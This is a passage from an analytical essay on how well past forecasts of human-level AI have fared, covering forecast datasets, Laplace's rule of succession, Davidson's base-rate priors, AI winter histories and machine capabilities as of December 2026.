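The printed numbers add up to 75, not 65. The last one should probably be 19, which gives the right total. It also fits Muehlhauser's percentage, because the 46 forecasts in the first three groups are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75.

The futurists discussed AI on the same mailing lists or corresponded with people who did, so their 18 forecasts are far from independent. Kruel's interviewees were more diverse and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. But Kruel asked them all much the same questions within about two years, so over a third of the collection amounts to a small survey from 2011 and 2012. The AGI researchers among them had a median date of 2031, about twenty years ahead, and their forecasts alone would have added noticeably to any cluster at 15 to 25 years.

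Muehlhauser suspects that the collection reflects where its compilers looked. They worked for the institute that created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, belonged to the circle of futurists. Researchers with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. Muehlhauser also found several early forecasts that the collection lacks. He warns that its compilers often relied on secondary sources, which he frequently found to differ from the originals.

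One of the original findings, that forecasters disagree enormously, holds up fairly well. If their dates are often fifty years apart, most of them must be wrong by decades, whatever happens. But some of the disagreement is about what to predict. When Kruel asked about machines roughly as good as humans, Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. Pei Wang took the question to be about a machine that processes information on the same principles as a person, even if its abilities are different.

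### What is missing from the 1950s and 1960s

The cleaned collection contains five forecasts by AI scientists from before 1971, and six statements of any kind from before 1980. Armstrong's uncleaned version had thirteen entries from before 1980, but Grace found that two of them were the same survey. Michie's survey was listed once under his name and once under Firschein and Coles, who had reprinted his results. It covered more than sixty researchers, but even counted twice, it carried only as much weight as two individual forecasts.

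Armstrong noted that people in the early days of computing were very willing to say that AI was impossible. That claim gives no date to plot, so sceptics like Mortimer Taube, who firmly disagreed with Simon, are mostly absent from the record and don't affect the averages. Later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two", which does count as a date. Some of the apparent shift from early optimism to later caution may therefore come from sceptics changing how they expressed their doubts.

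Armstrong also wrote that nobody before the 1990s had predicted a wait of more than fifty years. This is true of the forecasts he collected, but others from the period were longer. Turing said in 1952 that a machine with a real chance in an unrestricted test was at least 100 years away. In 1957, Berkeley estimated that the intelligent machines on his list would take 50 to 100 years, and McCarthy's 1977 range extended to 500 years.

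Adding these three forecasts to the six would weaken the result considerably. By Armstrong's midpoint rule, Berkeley's and McCarthy's fall well beyond the 30-year median, and Turing's does on any reading. Six of the nine early statements would be below the median, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 25% of the time, compared with 1.6% for six out of six. One could object that Berkeley was describing several specialised machines, or that McCarthy was refusing to commit himself. A thorough search might also turn up more short forecasts. Still, the original conclusion is not secure, because three more quotations can undo it.

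The collection shows, as their own writings do, that several leading researchers publicly expected human-level machines within a generation. It can't establish how common that view was, because the six statements were not chosen to be representative. It also can't show whether experts of the time forecast differently from other people, because it includes no AGI researchers from before 2000 and only three people from that period who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

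The collected record is an equally poor basis for saying that early forecasters tended to choose dates about twenty years away. The best-known forecasts seem to fit that pattern. Simon looked 20 years ahead in 1960, and Good looked 20 years ahead in 1958, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. But three of these four forecasts are Good's, made as he revised his own guess.

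## What failed forecasts imply about new ones

Simon's date for machines that could do any human work passed in 1980, and the last of Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine passed in 2004. The argument that anyone who gives a date now will therefore be wrong too relies on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The argument's strength depends on which cases are comparable and on why the earlier forecasters went wrong.

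### What a missed date shows

A missed date shows that the forecast was too early, but not that human-level machines will never exist or are even still far off. Every predicted date that passes before an invention arrives is wrong, so people will have seen only failed forecasts whether the invention is a century away or a day away.

Computer chess shows how a failed forecast can mislead people about what comes next. In 1996 Kasparov beat Deep Blue by four points to two, which Colin Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, calls AI's lowest point. Nearly forty years had passed since Simon predicted a computer champion within ten. Someone relying on that failed forecast would have expected Deep Blue to lose again in 1997, but it won. The 1996 score was better evidence, because a program that takes two points out of six from the world champion can't be far from winning.

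Missed dates are some evidence of how wrong forecasters tend to be. The machine Turing predicted took 75 years instead of 50. The computer chess champion Simon predicted took 40 years instead of 10, and the theorem he predicted took 69 instead of 10. If a new forecast of ten years is wrong by the same factors, the wait will be between 15 and 70 years. Three cases are far too few to rely on, though, and leaving out predictions that have still not come true makes the forecasters look better than they were.

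The number of failed forecasts is also weak evidence of how difficult the task is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing an argument from history by imagining that history had gone a little differently. If Simon and Good had kept their guesses private, there would be fewer failed forecasts, but a human-level machine would be just as hard to build. The number of years people have worked without success is a better measure of difficulty.

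### Laplace's rule in 1966

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Forecasters can apply his answer, the rule of succession, to years of failure in AI. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and at the start every chance between 0 and 100% counts as equally likely. This is equivalent to counting one success and one failure before the first year, so after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

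By 1966 ten years had passed since the Dartmouth summer project. The chance of another failure was 11/12 in the next year, 12/13 in the year after that, and so on. The chance of failing for twenty more years was

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 30/31 = 11/31.

The chance of a human-level machine by 1986 was therefore 20/31, or about 65%. In general, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). For the forecast Simon made in 1960, which covered the next twenty years, the formula gives 80%.

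These figures are far too high because of the starting assumption. Before any work has begun, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With two-year trials, the chance of success within the first ten years is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%. In 1966 there was reason to expect a long wait and people had been watching for only a short time, and the research group Epoch AI warns that the rule performs particularly badly under those conditions.

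Davidson kept the method but chose a lower chance for the first year, with 1 in 300 as the central estimate. This amounts to pretending to have seen one success and 299 failures. After ten more failures, the sum for the next twenty years becomes

309/310 × 310/311 × … × 328/329 = 309/329,

which leaves a 20/329 chance of success, or about 6%. The same ten years of failure thus give 65% or 6%, depending on what one believed beforehand.

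| Chance of success in the first year | Next 20 years, seen from 1966 | Next 20 years, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 65% | 22% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

Past failures are a strong reason for people who expected quick success to lower their estimates, but a weak one for people whose estimates were already modest. Between 1966 and 2026, someone who started with Laplace's assumption should have become much more doubtful. Someone who started at 1 in 300 should hardly have changed their mind, because that assumption gave an 81% chance that the first seventy years would pass without success. Davidson concluded that the failures up to 2020 were not strong evidence against success by 2036. Putting the chance much below 5% would require other evidence, or an expectation from the start that the work would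 take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Choosing the comparable cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-year chance. The last column below gives the results of applying the formula to his figures.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Success between 1966 and 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 | 0.7% to 25% |
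| transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | below 16%, perhaps below 6% |
| inventions that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 13% |
| notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | about 10% |

Davidson considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant class. He listed eleven that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, but lowered his estimate because the list left out fields that failed. His reviewers suggested harsher comparisons, such as the ancient ambitions to live forever, make gold cheaply from lead or fly to the Moon, though people did reach the Moon in 1969.

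The best data are on mathematical conjectures, but Davidson thought resolving them was the least like building a human-level machine. They also show how a base rate can go out of date. The Riemann hypothesis went unresolved for 167 years, close to the average wait implied by a yearly chance of 1 in 170. For nearly all of that time only people worked on it, but in 2026 an AI model did much of the work, so the old yearly rate is a poor guide to how long the remaining conjectures will stay open.

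The historian Thomas Haigh wrote in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023) that forecasters of the same era were also too optimistic about computer graphics, databases, scientific computing and communication by computer, but that progress in those fields eventually surpassed their predictions. He contrasted these fields with AI, where the early methods had failed to deliver what Simon promised. The contrast is weaker now that machines have done much of what Simon predicted, although mostly by other methods. If the early AI forecasts were like the other computing forecasts, their failure by 1980 was weak evidence about whether they would come true later.

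None of these classes is obviously right. Armstrong and colleagues note that people who reason this way rarely justify their grouping except by saying that the cases look similar, although the method improves accuracy in some fields.

Counting calendar years also treats 1956, when AI had a handful of researchers, as equal to a year in which large companies spend billions of dollars on it. Davidson therefore tried counting researchers' working years and computing power instead. His central estimate for success by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' working years and 15% using computing power. After combining several versions, he settled on 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. He defined success as programs that could do virtually any mental task as well as any human for no more money, which is a higher standard than matching an ordinary adult.

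### Why the early forecasters were so optimistic

The early failures are a better reason to doubt new forecasts if people are still making the same mistakes. One mistake that may persist is what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Hubert Dreyfus's description of it as the belief that the first programs lie on a continuous path to AI, so that any improvement counts as progress.

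Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1971 shows why the belief was attractive. The program answered typed questions about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It could work out what the word "it" referred to and explain its own actions, so it looked like the beginning of a machine that understood English. But each verb had its own code, written for a world with only a few kinds of object. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), also by Haigh, reports that Winograd later said the famous dialogue was carefully scripted and the program never worked reliably even within its small world.

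Some first steps do lead to further progress, however. Mitchell listed three systems that people had hailed as steps towards general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering program Watson, and the language model GPT-3. Today's general systems owe little to the methods of Deep Blue or Watson, but GPT-3's successors, which are larger and improved models of the same kind, can prove important theorems. The fallacy is to assume without evidence that a method can be extended because it had an early success. By 2021 researchers had some evidence that language models could be extended, because the models had improved steadily as they got larger, whereas nobody had shown the same for SHRDLU.

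Early researchers also knew little about human thought. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes several histories on this. According to Harvey Newquist, most early researchers thought they would find out how people think within a matter of years. Daniel Crevier wrote that their methods worked only on carefully simplified problems, and that by the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had ten years earlier. Nils Nilsson reported that McCarthy said in 2006 that the Dartmouth project had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought."

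Early forecasts failed partly because people don't notice how much work their minds do. Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. A forecaster who saw a program do something people find hard could easily assume that programs would soon do what people find easy. Forecasters can still make this mistake, though it matters less for methods that learn from examples, because their designers don't have to work out how people do the task.

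Historians also point to the pressure to win funding. AI depended on a few government sponsors, needed expensive computers and had little to sell. Haigh writes that researchers therefore had to persuade sponsors that spectacular success was close. Moravec told Crevier that researchers had promised too much to ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

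This explains some exaggeration in the late 1960s better than it explains Simon's predictions. Garvey argues that the 1957 speech helped bring ARPA's money to AI, and quotes Simon and Newell saying they wanted leaders to pay attention to the subject. But ARPA did not exist until 1958, and according to Haigh, Simon and Newell's university did not have substantial ARPA funding until the 1970s. ARPA also gave money to well-connected groups without requiring specific results, so those groups had less need to promise a date.

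Simon seems to have believed his forecasts. Haigh quotes him writing in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in every function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years", which also supports a literal reading of his famous sentence about machines doing any work a man can do. Shannon was less consistently sceptical than his best-known doubts suggest. Mitchell quotes him as saying in 1961 that he expected something fairly close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

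The financial incentive is at least as strong today, since AI companies need investors to pay for expensive computing. That is a good reason to discount forecasts from people who are raising money, but not much reason to doubt those with nothing to gain.

### Boom and winter

People who argue from failed forecasts often add that AI goes through cycles of boom and bust. In the usual account, which Garvey and Mitchell both give, the enthusiasm of the 1960s ended in an "AI winter" of lost confidence and funding in the 1970s, and a second boom in the early 1980s ended in another winter. If AI always follows this cycle, the present boom should also end in a winter.

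Haigh argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened. The main American society for AI enthusiasts, SIGART, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Books also mentioned artificial intelligence increasingly often through the 1970s. Britain's critical Lighthill report of 1973, which people usually blame for the winter, had the narrower purpose of justifying the withdrawal of money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. In the same year, the US Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military use, a rule not aimed at AI in particular.

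Membership figures measure interest rather than funding, and Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered. Members of those laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, which would explain why their experience came to be treated as the history of the whole field. But Nilsson, who worked at one of them, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", which supports Haigh.

Haigh does not dispute the later winter. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and then found that they had to hire new specialists to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale had described a worst case in which, within five years, the money would disappear and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term AI. He called this unlikely, but much of it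 happened within those five years. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to mention artificial intelligence in job applications.

That collapse is weak evidence about human-level machines, because Muehlhauser found that the preceding boom mainly concerned narrow commercial programs. Simon's generation is therefore the only large group of forecasters whose predicted dates for human-level machines failed before a loss of confidence, and one case is not enough to establish a cycle.

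It is also unclear how much the different periods have in common. On the web page *AI History Project*, Haigh writes that the things people have called AI since the 1950s have very little technical continuity, but share the name and the talk of a revolution that "always lay a decade away". On this view, the failure of expert systems is almost no evidence about language models, but the repeated promises of a revolution within a decade are a good reason to be wary of new ones.

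In *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, Galanos (2023) argues against describing AI's history as a series of summers and winters. Galanos argues that AI and the internet developed together, and that treating their histories separately obscures how much each owed to the other. Language models are a strong example, since they learned largely from text on the web.

Mitchell expected in 2021 that the cycle would probably continue. More than five years later, no new winter has arrived.

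### Forecasts that were too slow

People who only collect predictions that were too optimistic will miss the forecasters who were too pessimistic. Two textbooks gave little or no space to neural networks, the method behind today's leading systems. In one, published in 1983 and quoted by Haigh, Elaine Rich wrote that nobody had succeeded with learning programs that start from a random network, and that the book would not discuss them further. The other, a competing textbook by Patrick Winston, did not mention neural networks.

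In 2021 Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder to build than people expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year. Cotra's central date of 2052 for transformative AI now looks too late as well. AI researchers moved their own predicted dates much earlier between the surveys of 2016 and 2024, which suggests most had not expected the progress of those years.

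Mitchell's article also quotes several optimistic statements whose dates have now passed:

| Statement | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million self-driving cars on the road (*Business Insider*) | 2016 | 2020 | wrong; driverless taxis operate in some cities |
| over a million fully self-driving Teslas (Elon Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | wrong |
| better than people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition (Mark Zuckerberg, as a goal for Facebook) | 2015 | 2020 to 2025 | partly achieved, mostly in language |
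| human-level AI (Shane Legg) | 2008 | mid-2020s | close, depending on the definition |

The most modest of these predictions, about cars, failed completely, while Legg's much bolder one came close. Legg was looking about 17 years ahead, within the range of 15 to 25 years that people often mock. Anyone who distrusted every forecast of that length would have dismissed one of the best.

### Machines in December 2026

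By December 2026, AI models could complete long software tasks, translate, summarise documents, pass for human in a short conversation and prove important theorems.

AI systems could not do all of an ordinary adult's intellectual work. They still made mistakes that few adults would make, and in most jobs people had to set their tasks and check the results. Robots lagged well behind, and none could take over the cooking, cleaning and repairs in an unfamiliar house. Moravec's observation about perception and movement still largely held more than thirty years after he made it.

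The Minsky quotation in Life, though disputed, lists abilities that can be compared with those of current machines. A language model can discuss Shakespeare, tell a joke and probably give sound advice on office politics, but it has no body for greasing a car or having a fight. Machines can now walk, talk, see and write, as the US Navy expected of the perceptron in 1958, though they walk and see less reliably than people. The Navy also expected it to reproduce itself and be conscious, but machines do not build copies of themselves unaided, and nobody knows how to tell whether they are conscious.

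These results should change how much weight a base rate gets. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to success, and warned that this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the systems of the time were far from human level. Including that evidence now would raise the estimates. His 8% chance of success by 2036 means odds of 8 to 92. Suppose machines as capable as those of 2026 were ten times as likely to have appeared by now in a world where success comes by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The odds then become 80 to 92, a chance of about 47%. The factor of ten is only an illustration. A factor of three gives 21%, and a factor of thirty gives 72%. The disagreement is then mainly about how strongly today's machines indicate that success is near, and counting the failures of the 1960s does little to settle it.

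Critics were wrong to dismiss the predicted abilities in the early forecasts as absurd. Machines can now do much of what was predicted, including things that critics thought digital computers could never do. But the critics were right to doubt the dates. In 1960 Simon expected machines to be able to replace every worker by 1980, and they still cannot.
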